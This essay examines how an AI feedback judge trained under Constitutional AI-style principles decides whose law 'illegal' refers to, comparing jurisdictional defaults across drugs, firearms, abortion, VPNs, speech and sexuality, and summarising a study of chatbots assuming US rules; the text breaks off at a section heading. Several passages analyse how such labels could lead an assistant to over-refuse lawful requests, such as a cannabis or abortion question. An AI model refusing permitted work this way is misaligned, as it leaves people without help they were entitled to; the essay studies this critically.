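# Whose law an AI feedback model applies when it judges a request illegal

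## What the judge is asked, and what the word "illegal" leaves out

AI feedback is a method of training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. One model writes answers, another grades them against written instructions, and the developer trains on the grades. Earlier methods used grades from paid human workers. The grading model is called the AI feedback model, or the judge, and each written instruction is called a principle. The judge's verdict on which of two answers is better is called a preference label. Developers often store it as a probability.

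The judge's principles commonly require it to mark down answers that help with anything illegal, usually without naming a country. This hardly matters for theft, which is a crime everywhere, but it matters a good deal for drugs, guns, abortion information, VPNs (software that hides an internet user's location), speech and sexuality, where what is lawful in one country can mean prison in another. The judge must then either settle on a country or judge without one, and its judgments shape a chatbot that people use all over the world.

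### From a principle to a trained model

The best-known form of the method comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant to avoid harm without human labels for harm. Apart from a few worked examples, the only human guidance on harm was a short list of principles, which they called a constitution. They still used human ratings for helpfulness.

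Training ran in two stages. The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would therefore go along with harmful requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these, and a language model wrote the rest. After each answer, the researchers told the model to criticize it using a principle picked at random from a list of 16, then to rewrite it in light of the criticism. The model did this four times per prompt. The researchers then took a fresh pretrained model and trained it further on the rewritten answers and on ordinary helpful ones.

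In one of their examples, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model replied with the name of an app. In its critique, the model called the hacking an invasion of privacy and "possibly illegal", and in its rewritten answer it warned of legal trouble. The prompt didn't specify a location, and neither the critique nor the rewrite mentioned a statute or a country.

At the next stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to the same prompt. A separate language model, the judge, receives the conversation, one random principle from another list of 16, and the two answers as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. The researchers take the probability that the judge gives to each option as the continuation of the text, rescale the two probabilities to add up to one, and keep them as the label. A label of 0.69 for A means that the judge gave 69 percent of the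 combined probability to A and 31 percent to B.

Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than labels of 0 or 1. They suspected this was because the judge was well calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the answers it scores 0.7 turn out to be the better ones. Calibration can only be checked against a right answer, and when the better answer depends on the reader's country, there is no right answer until someone specifies the country.

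Next the researchers trained a preference model, which gives any answer a single score, on 182,831 of the judge's comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant wrote answers, the preference model scored them, and training pushed the assistant towards answers that scored higher. The judge took no part in this step, so its readings of the principles reached the assistant only through the scores.

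In a variant of the method, the judge reasoned in writing before it chose. Its reasoning usually ended by explicitly naming one option, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 100 percent. The researchers limited them to between 40 and 60 percent because the trained assistants otherwise gave more extreme responses.

### Where the word appears

Two of the 16 principles for the comparison stage contain the word "illegal". One is an instruction to avoid answers that "encourage or support illegal, violent, or unethical behavior". The other is an instruction to choose the less harmful answer, "paying close attention to whether each response encourages illegal, unethical or immoral activity". Neither specifies a country or includes an instruction to infer one from the conversation. If each principle was equally likely to be drawn, an eighth of the comparisons, about 23,000, used a principle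 containing the word. The judge could still consider the law under the other 14 principles, since it may count lawbreaking as a harm when looking for the less harmful answer.

Six of the 16 critique instructions also use the word "illegal" without naming a country. One lists violence, theft, hacking and robbery before other illegal activity, which steers the model towards acts that nearly every legal system punishes. But that instruction and one other call for the strongest argument that the answer was illegal or might encourage crime, which gives the model a reason to apply the strictest law it can find.

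Bai and colleagues picked the principles ad hoc, for research, and wrote in a footnote that developers should later adapt them to the "intended usage and location" of the model. They did not say how a developer should do that for a model that is used in every location at once.

Anthropic has since replaced the list with a long explanatory document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names no country's law either. It includes tasks that "might vary in legality across jurisdictions" among the topics that call for care, but gives no rule for choosing between the jurisdictions. Anthropic wrote on publication that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses, so the company still uses AI feedback. Anthropic also writes narrower training guidelines, some of which it may not publish, and those could name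 a country.

### A relation with four places

Grammar makes "illegal" look like "poisonous", a property that a thing has or lacks. In use it works more like "uphill", which tells a walker nothing until she knows where she is standing. Written out in full, the claim has four places to fill:

Illegal(a, j, t, p): act a breaks the law of jurisdiction j at time t when person p does it.

A jurisdiction is a territory or legal system with its own law, such as a country, a US state or the European Union. Changing the act, the person, the time or the jurisdiction can reverse the verdict even if the other three stay the same. Selling whisky in Chicago was a crime in 1925 but legal in 1935. A pharmacist may dispense morphine, but her neighbor may not. Today, an adult may legally grow a cannabis plant at home in some jurisdictions but not in others.

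Whether a request is illegal depends on the act, the time, the person and the jurisdiction, and a judge has something to go on for the first three. The request usually describes the act. The judge can assume the present time, but its knowledge of the law stops where its training data stop, so in practice it applies slightly outdated law. Askell and colleagues explicitly tell Claude to treat a user as an adult member of the public by default, unless there are signs to the contrary. They give no such default for the jurisdiction.

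Sometimes the conversation indicates the jurisdiction, as when a user mentions a city, a currency or a school system. Language helps less, since a question in Spanish could come from any of some twenty countries or from Texas. If nothing in the request shows where the person is or where the act would happen, the only other source is the principle, and a principle that uses the word "illegal" without naming a jurisdiction leaves the judge to supply one. Even naming a country may not be enough, because states, provinces and the European Union add laws of their own.

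This gap is easy to confuse with vagueness, which researchers have studied more. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares Constitutional AI to a legal system in which developers make the rules, the judge applies them and training enforces them. It objects that the judge's reading of a vague rule goes straight into training, with no equivalent of an appeal court to review it. Under a rule such as "minimize harm", a judge may count only physical injury in one case and include damage to feelings or reputation in the next. "Illegal" leaves open whose law applies. A lawyer in Lisbon and a lawyer in Jakarta can agree on exactly what the word means and still reach opposite verdicts on the same act, because their countries' laws differ.

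He and colleagues rewrote ambiguous rules and, separately, added instructions on how to interpret rules. They tested both changes on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and each made a panel of interpreters agree more often. More agreement is good evidence that a rule has become less vague, but poor evidence that the instructions specify the right country, since a panel whose members all silently applied US law would also agree often. A rewritten rule helps with this problem only if it specifies which law to use, for instance by naming a statute in the judge's instructions.

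### Three defaults

A judge without a country in its instructions could follow any of three rules that are simple enough to state exactly.

- United States default: the judge treats a request without a place as if US law governed it. In the notation above, it sets j to the United States every time.
- Strictest-law default: the judge calls an act illegal if any jurisdiction it considers forbids it. It tries one value of j after another and stops at the first prohibition. The verdict depends on how many jurisdictions it tries, and adding one can only lengthen the list of illegal acts.
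- General-crime default: the judge calls an act illegal if it resembles what people commonly think of as crime, without consulting any legal system. This amounts to filling j with an imaginary country whose code contains whatever sounds like crime.

It is seldom possible to tell from a single verdict which rule produced it. Bai and colleagues print a sample answer in which their trained assistant calls forcing homeless people into shelters "both unethical and illegal". Neither the question nor the answer mentions a country. An assistant trained under the United States default or either of the others could have written that sentence. Telling the defaults apart requires acts for which they lead to different verdicts. The table assumes that the strictest-law judge considers the United States and, if any country forbids the act, at least one that does.

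| Kind of act | United States default | Strictest-law default | General-crime default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every country forbids it and it looks like crime | illegal | illegal | illegal |
| US law forbids it, other countries allow it, and it does not look like crime | illegal | illegal | legal |
| US law allows it, another country forbids it, and it does not look like crime | legal | illegal | legal |
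| US law allows it, another country forbids it, and it looks like crime | legal | illegal | illegal |
| No country forbids it, but it looks like crime | legal | legal | illegal |

Only the strictest-law default treats an act as illegal when it seems innocent and is legal in the United States but forbidden in some other country. Lawful acts that merely sound bad are illegal only under the general-crime default. The United States default is never the only one to call an act illegal, because a strictest-law judge also forbids whatever US law forbids. Its verdict differs from both of the others only when it permits something that looks criminal and that other countries ban. Buying a handgun may be an example.

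An actual judge model may not follow any of these rules exactly. If it returns probabilities, it can give weight to the laws of more than one country, and its label will then be a blend.

### One question about cannabis

Suppose someone asks how many cannabis plants an adult may grow at home, without saying where. Answer A gives a number. Answer B refuses, saying it cannot help with illegal drugs. The principle drawn for the judge is about encouraging illegal activity, so what matters is whether growing the plants, which the user might do later, is legal.

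Say that the judge would give A a probability of 0.9 if it assumed a country that allows home growing, and 0.2 if it assumed one that forbids it. (The numbers are invented for the illustration.) If it puts weight w on the permissive country and the rest on the other, the label for A is

0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w.

With w at 0.7 the label is 0.69, and the judge prefers the reply. With w at 0.3 it is 0.41, and the judge prefers the refusal. The preference switches at w = 3/7, or about 0.43. The question, the two answers and the principle are the same in both cases, and only an unstated guess about where the person lives differs.

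Each default treats this arithmetic differently. A strictest-law judge that considers the forbidding country returns 0.2 whatever the weights are. A judge that defaults to United States law still has to choose between federal and state law, since many states' cannabis laws conflict with federal law. A general-crime judge has no w, and its label depends on how much a question about home-grown cannabis sounds like drug dealing.

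Written reasoning would change the size of the effect but not its direction. A judge that reasons in words tends to settle on one country in each run and pick an answer accordingly, and the 40 to 60 percent limit then turns every pick into a label of 0.6 or 0.4. Over many similar questions, the average label for A is about 0.54 if the judge picks A in 69 percent of runs and about 0.48 if it picks A in 41 percent, so the preferred answer still flips.

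The preference model is then trained on the label. In the usual design, the logistic function converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one beats the other. A label of 0.69 therefore corresponds to a score for A about 0.80 above B's, and a label of 0.41 to one about 0.36 below. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to get higher scores, not to reproduce the 69 to 31 split, so a mild preference in the labels can become a consistent one in the assistant. One comparison out of 182,831 would not have this effect, but a judge that leans the same way on every such question could. The human comparisons for helpfulness, however, presumably push the assistant towards replying.

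Training produces one assistant for everybody, so the same model answers an adult in a country that allows home growing and an adult in a country that forbids it when they type the same words. If the labels favored the reply, the person in the country that forbids it gets a number that does not apply there and may be encouraged to break the law. If the labels favored the refusal, the person in the country that allows it meets over-refusal, meaning that the assistant declines a request that was lawful and harmless there.

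A better answer would say that the limit depends on the country and ask which one the person means. The judge in the 2022 procedure cannot write that answer or put the question to the user. It only chooses between two answers, so it can reward the better one only when the assistant happens to have produced it. The label also doesn't record which country's law the judge applied. A developer who later finds the assistant refusing the cannabis question will see a pair of numbers in the training data, and can't tell whose law led to the refusal unless the judge reasoned in writing and somebody kept the text.

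## Six areas of law where countries disagree

An adult in Toronto may grow four cannabis plants at home. The same plants would break provincial law in Montreal and could bring a long prison sentence in Singapore. Countries also disagree about guns, abortion, VPNs, speech and sexuality. The law in several of these areas changed during 2026, so a model that identifies the right country can still apply outdated law.

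### Drugs

Canada legalized cannabis in October 2018. Adults may carry up to 30 grams in public and a household may grow four plants, but the provinces can set stricter rules. Quebec forbids home growing, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld that ban in 2023. Germany has let each adult grow three plants since April 2024.

Singapore's Misuse of Drugs Act punishes taking cannabis with up to ten years in prison, and trafficking in more than 500 grams can bring the death penalty. The act also covers citizens and permanent residents who take drugs abroad. A Singaporean student who smokes cannabis in Toronto therefore breaks Singapore's law, even though smoking it is legal there.

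In the United States, federal and state law disagree about marijuana. Federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules, and marijuana has long been in Schedule I, the strictest, which is for drugs with no accepted medical use. About half of the states let adults use it for pleasure. On April 23, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced an order moving marijuana products to the milder Schedule III if the Food and Drug Administration has approved them or a state medical marijuana license covers them. It also announced a hearing on whether to move the rest. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had filed its final brief by November 9 (Angell, 2026, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*). The official record, DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* (2026), contains transcripts from eleven days of hearings. By October 30, the agency had begun granting federal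 approval to more than 900 medical dispensaries (Zimmermann, 2026, *DEA begins granting federal approval to over 900 medical marijuana dispensaries*).

A patient in Denver who buys cannabis from a shop with a medical license now has a Schedule III drug under federal law. Her neighbor, who grows six plants for recreational use as Colorado allows, still has a Schedule I drug. Even if a feedback model assumes US law, it would have to determine which of them is asking.

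US law is sometimes stricter than the law in other countries. Every state sets the age for buying alcohol at 21, while Britain sets it at 18 and Germany lets 16-year-olds buy beer.

### Firearms

The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects a right to own guns, and in 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that this right covers keeping a handgun at home for self-defense. Federal law does not require buyers to have a license, but licensed dealers must run a background check. Some states, including Illinois, also require a permit.

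Great Britain outlawed nearly all private handguns in 1997, the year after a gunman killed sixteen children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane. Farmers and sport shooters can still own rifles and shotguns with a police certificate. The handgun ban doesn't apply in Northern Ireland, where the police can license a handgun, even for personal protection.

Japan bans handguns for almost everyone outside the police and the military. A civilian who wants a shotgun for hunting or sport has to attend a class, pass a written exam and a shooting test, and go through medical and police checks.

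Whether a gun is legal often depends on whether its owner has a permit, not just on the country. Keeping a shotgun at home in Osaka, for example, is legal only with a permit. A user who asks how to store a shotgun will rarely mention a permit, so the feedback model must assume either that the user has one or that they don't.

American gun law also keeps changing. In *Where voters stand on state ballot measures*, Treisman (2026) counted 146 statewide measures in the 2026 midterm cycle, with guns among the topics.

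### Abortion

The US Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion in June 2022 and left the matter to the states. The *Abortion in the United States Dashboard* from KFF, a health policy research organization, lists 13 states that banned abortion as of November 16, 2026, including Texas, Idaho and Indiana. Another six had limits between 6 and 12 weeks of pregnancy in August, according to KFF's *Key Facts on Abortion in the United States*, and most of the others allowed abortion until the fetus could survive outside the womb, at around 24 weeks. Nine states and the District of Columbia had no limit in April, according to KFF's *State Profiles for Women's Health*.

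The number of states that ban abortion also varies by source. *2026 Repro Wrap Up* (Davis, Lubinsky and colleagues, 2026), written for the advocacy group Reproductive Freedom for All, counts 21. KFF lists 13 bans and six early limits, 19 in total, so Davis and colleagues presumably treat some later limits as bans too. A model trained on both counts has learned two meanings of "banned".

Such a fact can go out of date quickly, as it did in Wyoming. The state's supreme court struck down a total abortion ban in January 2026. The governor then signed a ban from six weeks, which a district judge blocked in April. A model whose training data ended between the signing and the April ruling would have learned of the six-week ban but not that it was blocked. In November, Missouri voters rejected a ban on most abortions and Virginia voters added a right to reproductive freedom to their constitution,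 according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026). Nevada voters backed an abortion-rights measure, and Idaho voters rejected one.

Some states also try to apply their laws outside their borders. A Texas law in force since December 2025 lets private citizens sue people elsewhere who mail abortion pills into the state. A doctor in New York can therefore follow New York law and still be sued in Texas.

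Since January 2021, Poland has allowed abortion only if the pregnancy endangers the woman's life or health or results from a crime. Polish law does not punish the woman herself, but anyone who helps her outside those grounds faces up to three years in prison. In Germany, abortion on request is unlawful but is not punished in the first twelve weeks if the woman has had counseling and then waited three days. A feedback model that can only answer "illegal" or "not illegal" will mislead her either way, since "illegal" wrongly suggests that she could be punished and "not illegal" misstates the criminal code.

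### VPNs

Most countries, including the United States, let people use VPNs as they like. Russia is stricter. According to *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026), a history by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, the law of November 2017 required VPN providers to block the sites on the state's banned list and telecom operators to cut off providers that refused. It did not ban VPNs outright, and the authorities exempted themselves and companies that needed open access for technical reasons.

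Later rules have put more pressure on VPN users without quite banning VPNs. Since September 2025, Russians have faced fines for deliberately searching for "extremist" material online, whether or not they use a VPN to do it. CNews' *Наличие VPN стало доводом для отправки в СИЗО* (2026), a report in the Russian technology press, describes investigators citing a suspect's VPN as a reason to hold him in custody before trial. TechRadar's *Russia charges teenager for listening to a banned song using a VPN* covers a case in which the teenager used a VPN to reach a song on a banned list. Meduza's *Russia says it’s fighting scammers* covers a ministry's proposal, not yet law, that would push VPN services off Russian servers. The same ministry wants VPN users to pay much more for mobile internet.

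China permits only VPNs that the state has approved, and police have fined individuals for using others. The United Arab Emirates allows VPNs for ordinary purposes, but under a 2021 cybercrime law, anyone who disguises an internet address to commit or hide a crime faces prison and a fine of at least 500,000 dirhams (about $136,000).

A request for help setting up a VPN looks the same in China, the Emirates and Russia. In China, the legality of using one depends mainly on whether the state approved the service. In the Emirates, and to a large extent in Russia, it depends on what the person does once connected. The request usually won't include either fact.

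### Speech

In Germany, anyone who publicly denies or plays down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace risks up to five years in prison. In the United States, the First Amendment protects the same statement. Since a 1969 Supreme Court ruling, it has even protected calls to break the law, unless the speaker intends to cause immediate lawless action and is likely to succeed.

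Pakistan's penal code prescribes death for insulting the Prophet Muhammad. Courts have passed that sentence many times, although the state has not carried it out. Thailand punishes insults to the king, the queen, the heir or the regent with three to fifteen years in prison for each offense, so a person can face decades in prison for a series of social media posts.

Thailand has also punished someone for words published in another country. In 2011 a court in Bangkok jailed Joe Gordon, a Thai-born American, for posting translated parts of a banned biography of the king. He had posted them while living in Colorado, where that was legal, and police arrested him when he visited Thailand. He received a royal pardon in 2012.

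Denmark abolished its blasphemy offense in 2017, but in December 2023, after a series of public Quran burnings, it made it a crime to treat religious scriptures improperly in public.

### Sexuality

ILGA World's *Pride Month*, an update from an international federation of LGBTI groups, counted 65 United Nations member states that criminalized consensual same-sex acts as of May 2026. Stewart (2026), in *Homosexuality is now illegal in 65 nations; total once was 90*, also counted 65 in November. Between the two counts, Niger joined the list by adopting such a law on June 11, and Trinidad and Tobago came off it. Stewart's total includes Indonesia, where only some regions have these laws.

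Trinidad's law on gay sex has changed three times in under nine years. The High Court found the ban unconstitutional in April 2018, and an appeals court partly restored it in March 2025. On November 10, 2026, the Privy Council in London, Trinidad's highest court, struck it down in a final ruling (ABC News, *Top UK appeals court rules gay sex not a crime*, 2026). The ban carried up to five years in prison, although the authorities had not enforced it in recent history. A model trained on text up to last summer will still classify gay sex as a crime there.

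The United States has had no enforceable ban on consensual gay sex since the Supreme Court decided *Lawrence v. Texas* in 2003, but Texas never removed the offense from its penal code. A feedback model that relied on the Texas statute without accounting for the ruling would wrongly treat the conduct as illegal.

In other countries same-sex conduct is legal, but courts still jail people under other laws. Türkiye does not criminalize it, but courts there jailed at least 62 people before trial this autumn, most of them in a sweep against queer activists and groups, according to Outright International's *The Reach of the Law* (2026). Prosecutors relied on laws about obscenity, prostitution and associations. Russia does not ban gay sex either, but on June 29 a court in Orenburg sentenced three nightclub employees to up to seven years in prison for taking part in an "extremist organization", the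 "international LGBT movement", which the Russian Supreme Court had outlawed in 2023. Someone in Orenburg who asks whether homosexuality is legal in Russia could get a correct answer that leaves out the risk she most needs to know about, which is prosecution for extremism.

Few countries are strict about everything. Stewart's list of repeals includes Singapore, which dropped its law against gay sex in 2022 but still hangs people for trafficking cannabis. Thailand has had same-sex marriage since January 2025 but imprisons people for insulting the king. Germany lets adults grow cannabis but prosecutes Holocaust deniers, while US federal law bans growing cannabis and permits Holocaust denial. A feedback model that applied the harshest rule on each subject would combine Singapore's drug law, Japan's gun law, Pakistan's blasphemy law and Niger's new law on sex, and no country has that combination.

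### Where the differences enter

In the notation Illegal(*a*, *j*, *t*, *p*), for act, jurisdiction, time and person, the laws above differ in every place but the act.

Whether an act is legal can depend on who does it, as with licenses and age limits, or on when they do it, as with the recent changes in Wyoming and Trinidad. It can also depend on the state or province. Quebec and Ontario have different rules, as do Texas and New Mexico, so naming "Canada" in the judge's instructions would not settle whether growing cannabis at home is legal.

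Laws that reach abroad do something that the notation handles badly. They make more than one value of *j* true of the same act. For the Singaporean student in Toronto,

Illegal(smoking cannabis, Canada, 2026, student) is false, and

Illegal(smoking cannabis, Singapore, 2026, student) is true.

Both statements describe laws that apply to her on the same evening. If the assistant asked only where she was, she would say "Toronto", and following its answer could lead to prison when she flew home. It would also have to ask about her citizenship. Joe Gordon's case is harder, because he broke Thai law from Colorado, and asking where he was would not have shown that Thai law mattered.

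### The act and the telling

A chatbot does not grow cannabis or carry a gun. It produces text, and the law on the text can differ from the law on the thing the text is about. A second relation is needed, with its own places:

Illegal(*tell(a)*, *j′*, *t*, *p′*).

Here *tell(a)* is the act of giving someone information about *a*. The person *p′* is whoever gives it, such as the company that runs the chatbot or a user who reposts the answer. The jurisdiction *j′* is one whose law covers the telling. Both can differ from the *p* and *j* of the act. The act and the telling can each be legal or illegal, and all four combinations exist.

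| | Telling people about it is lawful | Telling people about it can be an offense |
|---|---|---|
| **The act is lawful** | Using a VPN in the United States | Same-sex relations in Belarus |
| **The act is forbidden** | Growing cannabis under US federal law | Owning a gun without a permit in Japan |

Belarus has not punished gay sex since the 1990s, but in 2025 it passed Law No. 86-Z. ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Freedom of Expression* (2026) describes how the law classes "propaganda of homosexual relations" as harmful to children's psychological health. It took effect in January 2026. ILGA World reports that Kazakhstan has adopted a similar ban on sharing information. Russia's early VPN rules also restricted information about something lawful. In March 2018, when using a VPN was still legal, the internet regulator prohibited telecom operators from using the notice shown in place of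 a blocked site to explain how to get around the block.

Germany used to make it a crime to advertise abortions. In 2017 a court fined Kristina Hänel, a doctor, because her website stated that she performed abortions, which she could do without punishment. Parliament repealed the offense in 2022.

American law, by contrast, tends to protect information about an act even where the act itself is illegal. The First Amendment lets a publisher sell a guide to growing marijuana, though federal law forbids growing it. Texans may look up which states allow abortion and how to get there, and websites may tell them. Idaho tested the limits of this protection in 2023, when it made it a crime for an adult to recruit, harbor or transport a minor for an abortion without her parents' knowledge. In December 2024 a federal appeals court let the state enforce the parts on harboring and transporting but blocked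 the part on recruiting, which it thought likely to violate free speech. Guns are a partial exception. Since 2018 New Jersey has banned distributing files for 3D-printing a gun to anyone in the state who is not a licensed manufacturer.

Some countries punish both an act and sharing information about it, and the second rule often follows a crime that began with information. Japan extended its gun law in 2024, two years after a man shot the former prime minister Shinzo Abe with a homemade weapon. The law now punishes publicly inciting others to possess guns illegally, which can include posting instructions for making one. Outright International's *Reshaping Equality Through Law and Enforcement* describes a February 2026 draft bill in Senegal that would double the prison terms for same-sex conduct and raise the penalties for "promotion" of homosexuality. Senegal tightened its law in March.

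For speech offenses, whether an act is illegal and whether telling someone about it is illegal are nearly the same question, because the act is itself speech. The answers can still differ. Germany's Holocaust denial offense requires denial in public or at a meeting, and the law makes exceptions for teaching, research and art. A user who asks a chatbot what Holocaust deniers claim, and why historians reject it, does not come close to committing the offense. If he asks for a pamphlet arguing that the genocide never happened, he would commit the crime when he handed it out.

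A feedback model may confuse doing something illegal with explaining how to do it, because its instructions mix the two. The principles that Bai and colleagues used for comparing answers cover whether a response encourages illegal activity, which concerns what the user might do next. Two of their critique instructions also call for arguments that the response itself is illegal, which concerns publishing it. A model that has seen both kinds of wording could easily mistake "growing this is a crime" for "explaining this is a crime".

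Confusing the legality of an act with the legality of information about it produces two kinds of error. If the judge treats lawful information as an offense because the act is one, it marks down an answer that tells a Texan about abortion clinics in New Mexico, and the trained assistant becomes more likely to refuse her. If it treats information as harmless because the act is lawful, it may approve a guide to gay life for teenagers in Minsk without accounting for the trouble a Belarusian could face for reposting it. Whether an assistant should consider Belarusian propaganda law is a separate question, but a judge that never checks whether sharing the information is illegal will ignore that law by default, without anyone having decided that it should.

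Many information laws also depend on purpose or audience, such as incitement in Japan, children in Belarus, and the general public in Germany. The feedback model usually cannot tell who will read the answer or why the user wants it, so it has less evidence about these conditions than about the act itself.

### The verdict each default predicts

The six areas help distinguish the United States, strictest-law and general-crime defaults only if the question is narrow. The answer to "Are drugs illegal?" is yes under all three. The table therefore uses one specific act for each area, except drugs and speech, which have two. A person might ask about any of these acts without saying where they live. The verdicts cover whether the act is illegal, not whether giving information about it is. The strictest-law column again assumes that the judge considers at least one country that forbids the act.

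| Area | Act | United States default | Strictest-law default | General-crime default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | An adult grows three cannabis plants at home | illegal federally, legal in many states | illegal | probably illegal |
| Drugs | A 19-year-old buys a beer | illegal | illegal | legal |
| Firearms | An adult buys a handgun for home defense | legal for most adults | illegal | probably illegal |
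| Abortion | A woman ends a pregnancy at ten weeks | depends on the state | illegal | unclear |
| VPNs | Someone uses a VPN to read a blocked news site | legal | illegal | probably legal |
| Speech | Someone posts a joke insulting a king | legal | illegal | legal |
| Speech | Someone denies the Holocaust in public | legal | illegal | unclear |
| Sexuality | Two men have sex at home | legal | illegal | legal |

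Only the strictest-law default predicts "illegal" for the rows on the VPN, the joke about a king and sex between men. Regular verdicts of "illegal" on these rows would be hard to explain any other way. Verdicts of "legal" would be weaker evidence against that default, because a judge might look for the strictest law but miss Thailand's, and so call the joke legal.

Only the general-crime default predicts "legal" for a 19-year-old with a beer, since most of the world would not see that person as a criminal. A model that learned its idea of crime mainly from American text might still answer "illegal", and would then look like one that applies US law.

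The handgun is the best row for isolating the United States default, because US law allows the purchase but it would probably count as illegal under the other two defaults. The last column is uncertain because it depends on what a model associates with crime. An experimenter would have to measure that separately, for instance by asking the model how much each act resembles a crime before asking anything about law. Holocaust denial could serve the same purpose as the handgun if models associate it with crime.

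Cannabis and abortion are the least useful areas for telling which country's law a judge applies by default, because US law on both is divided. They are more useful for a follow-up test of whether a judge that leans towards US law applies federal law or the law of a particular state.

No row has "illegal" in the general-crime column alone. Each area is included because some country bans something in it, so the strictest-law default also gives "illegal" in every row. Only an act that sounds bad but is lawful everywhere, such as writing a novel in the voice of a poisoner, would get "illegal" from the general-crime default alone, and none of the six areas includes one.

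Serious harm is a confound in any test of whose law a judge applies. Making nerve gas, for example, is banned in practically every country, so the United States default, the strictest-law default and the general-crime default all give a probability close to 1 that the judge will call it illegal. That verdict therefore provides essentially no evidence for one default over another. A thousand such questions would be no better, though they would make the judge look consistent.

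The problem also affects acts on which countries disagree. One of Bai and colleagues' principles puts "illegal" in the same phrase as "violent" and "unethical". Handguns are dangerous in both Texas and Yorkshire, so a judge could mark down an answer about buying one because guns kill people, without considering any country's law. It may likewise penalize Holocaust denial because it is a cruel lie. Moral judgment could have the opposite effect on a question about sex between men. A model that treats the bans as unjust may answer "legal" even after recalling that 65 countries have them, and its verdict would then not show that it had searched foreign law.

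The beer and VPN requests are the cleanest items in the table because they involve little harm and raise little moral objection. For the others, the experimenter can keep the act the same and change only the place. A handgun is as deadly in Leeds as in Dallas, so if the judge's label drops when the user mentions Leeds, danger cannot explain the drop. Comparing both labels with the label for a request that mentions no place gives some idea of which law the judge assumed. If that request scores about the same as the Dallas one, this suggests US law. If it scores about the same as the Leeds one, the judge was using either a stricter country's law or its general idea of crime.

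## Do judges default to United States law?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have given a judge model or a safety classifier requests that don't mention a place and then worked out which country's law its verdicts followed. The nearest evidence is research on whose rules chatbots use when someone asks about the law without saying where they live. Chatbots mostly use American rules when asked in English and pushed for a single answer, but they almost never do in Chinese.

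### Sixty questions without a country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven chatbots 60 questions about taxes, work, health care, civil rights and government services. Each question was a short phrase, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". The researchers removed country names, statutes, agencies and local terms, and wrote each question in both English and Mandarin Chinese. Four of the models come from American developers (Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash) and three from Chinese ones (Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Chat).

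Every model answered every question in both languages under three conditions, for a total of 2,520 answers. The researchers either added no instruction, told the model to be a helpful assistant and answer concisely, or, in the one-answer condition, told it to give only one answer and state its best response.

A bilingual annotator read all the answers without knowing which model wrote which, and recorded whose rules each answer mainly used. An answer about US federal tax brackets and the Internal Revenue Service counted as American. One that gave both American and Chinese brackets counted as a comparison, and one that said most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates counted as generic. Wang and Suresh used a person because a model might make the same assumption they were trying to detect.

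The table gives the results in percent for the conditions with no instruction and with the one-answer instruction.

| Instruction | Developers | Language | US rules | Chinese rules | Another single jurisdiction | Several compared | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None | American | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
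| None | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| One answer | American | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| One answer | American | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| One answer | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| One answer | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

Without added instructions, the American models used US rules for 29.2 percent of the English questions. Otherwise they mostly compared countries or answered in general terms, which is reasonable when a question names no country. With an instruction to be helpful, the share using US rules was nearly the same, at 30.0 percent.

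When instructed to give one answer, the models almost stopped comparing jurisdictions. Together, the seven models then applied US rules to 74.5 percent of the questions asked in English and Chinese rules to 53.3 percent of those asked in Chinese. About 16 percent of the English answers used the rules of another single jurisdiction. Most of the remaining Chinese answers were generic. Only 10 of all 420 Chinese answers used US rules, and all 10 came from models with Chinese developers.

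### How far to trust the numbers

A second bilingual coder relabeled 150 answers, drawn from every combination of model, language and condition, and agreed with the original label on 125 of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.78, a good result for this kind of judgment.

All seven models used US rules in a larger share of answers in English than in Chinese, under all three conditions. Wang and Suresh redrew their sample of models and questions 5,000 times to see how much the results depended on which ones they had picked. For American models in the one-answer condition, the gap between English and Chinese was 69.6 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 55.8 to 81.7. The smallest gap, for Chinese models with no instruction, was 15.0 points (5.6 to 24.4). Every gap stayed positive when any one model or topic was dropped.

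The limits the researchers state mostly concern scope. They tested two languages and seven models, several of which now have successors. Their prompts were bare phrases, while a real user might mention a city or answer a follow-up question. They measured what the models wrote and did not study whether users noticed or acted on the wrong country's rules.

They also caution that the English and Chinese questions differ in wording as well as in language, as their list of questions shows. The English version has "labor unions" in American spelling and "antitrust", the American word for competition law. The Chinese version uses simplified characters, which mainland China and Singapore use but Taiwan and Hong Kong do not. The Chinese phrase for administrative reconsideration (*xingzheng fuyi*) is also the name of a procedure in mainland law. Some questions therefore hinted at a country after all,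 which probably widened the gap somewhat. These few words are unlikely to have produced all of it, since the gap remained whichever topic the researchers left out.

### What happens with ordinary questions

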